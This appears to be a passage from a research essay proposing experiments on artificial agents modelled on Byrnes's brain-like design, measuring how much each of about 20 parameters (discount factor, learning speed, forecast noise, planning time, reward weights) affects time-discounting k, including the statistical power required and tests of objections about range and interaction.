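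Researchers can use artificial agents to measure how much each parameter affects k. The agents would need the main parts of Byrnes's design, which are a learned model of the world, learned values for whole plans, and a fixed set of innate rewards. Researchers would pick perhaps 20 parameters, including the discount factor, the learning speed, the amount of noise in forecasts, the time allowed for planning and the weight on each innate reward. They would train many agents, changing one parameter at a time by 10%, and estimate each agent's k from its choices.

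The result for each parameter would be the change in ln k divided by the change in the logarithm of the parameter. A ratio of 1 means k changes in proportion to the parameter, and a ratio of 15 means a 10% increase in the parameter multiplies k by about four. If people differ by about 10% in each of 100 independent parameters, each ratio would have to be about 1.5 to produce the human spread in k. A single parameter with a ratio near 15 would strongly support the argument. If every ratio were 1 or less, the human spread would have to come either from large differences in parameters or mostly from experience.

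Small effects would be hard to detect, because agents with the same settings can learn very different things. If training runs with identical settings differ in ln k with an SD of 0.5, then comparing two settings with ten runs each gives a standard error of 0.5 × √(2/10) ≈ 0.22, which is larger than the 0.15 that one of 100 factors would contribute. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 200 runs per setting. The spread between runs with identical settings would also show how much agents can differ in patience without any difference in parameters.

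Varying how long an agent can plan would help to separate patience from foresight. *Glimpsing the future* proposes that impatience comes from imprecise mental simulation. If so, more mental effort should make choices both more patient and less random. If agents with more time to plan chose the later reward more often and more consistently, part of their impatience would come from poor simulation. If the extra time changed nothing, their impatience would more likely come from a setting or the rewards.

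Researchers could test the objection about range by changing each parameter tenfold and checking whether the ratios stay the same outside the range where the agents work well. They could test the objection about interaction by varying all the parameters at random together and checking whether the effects add up. Results from small agents in simple worlds could still mislead, because an AGI's patience might depend on a far richer model of the world. Repeating the experiment with larger and more capable agents would show whether the ratios grow or shrink as the agents improve.
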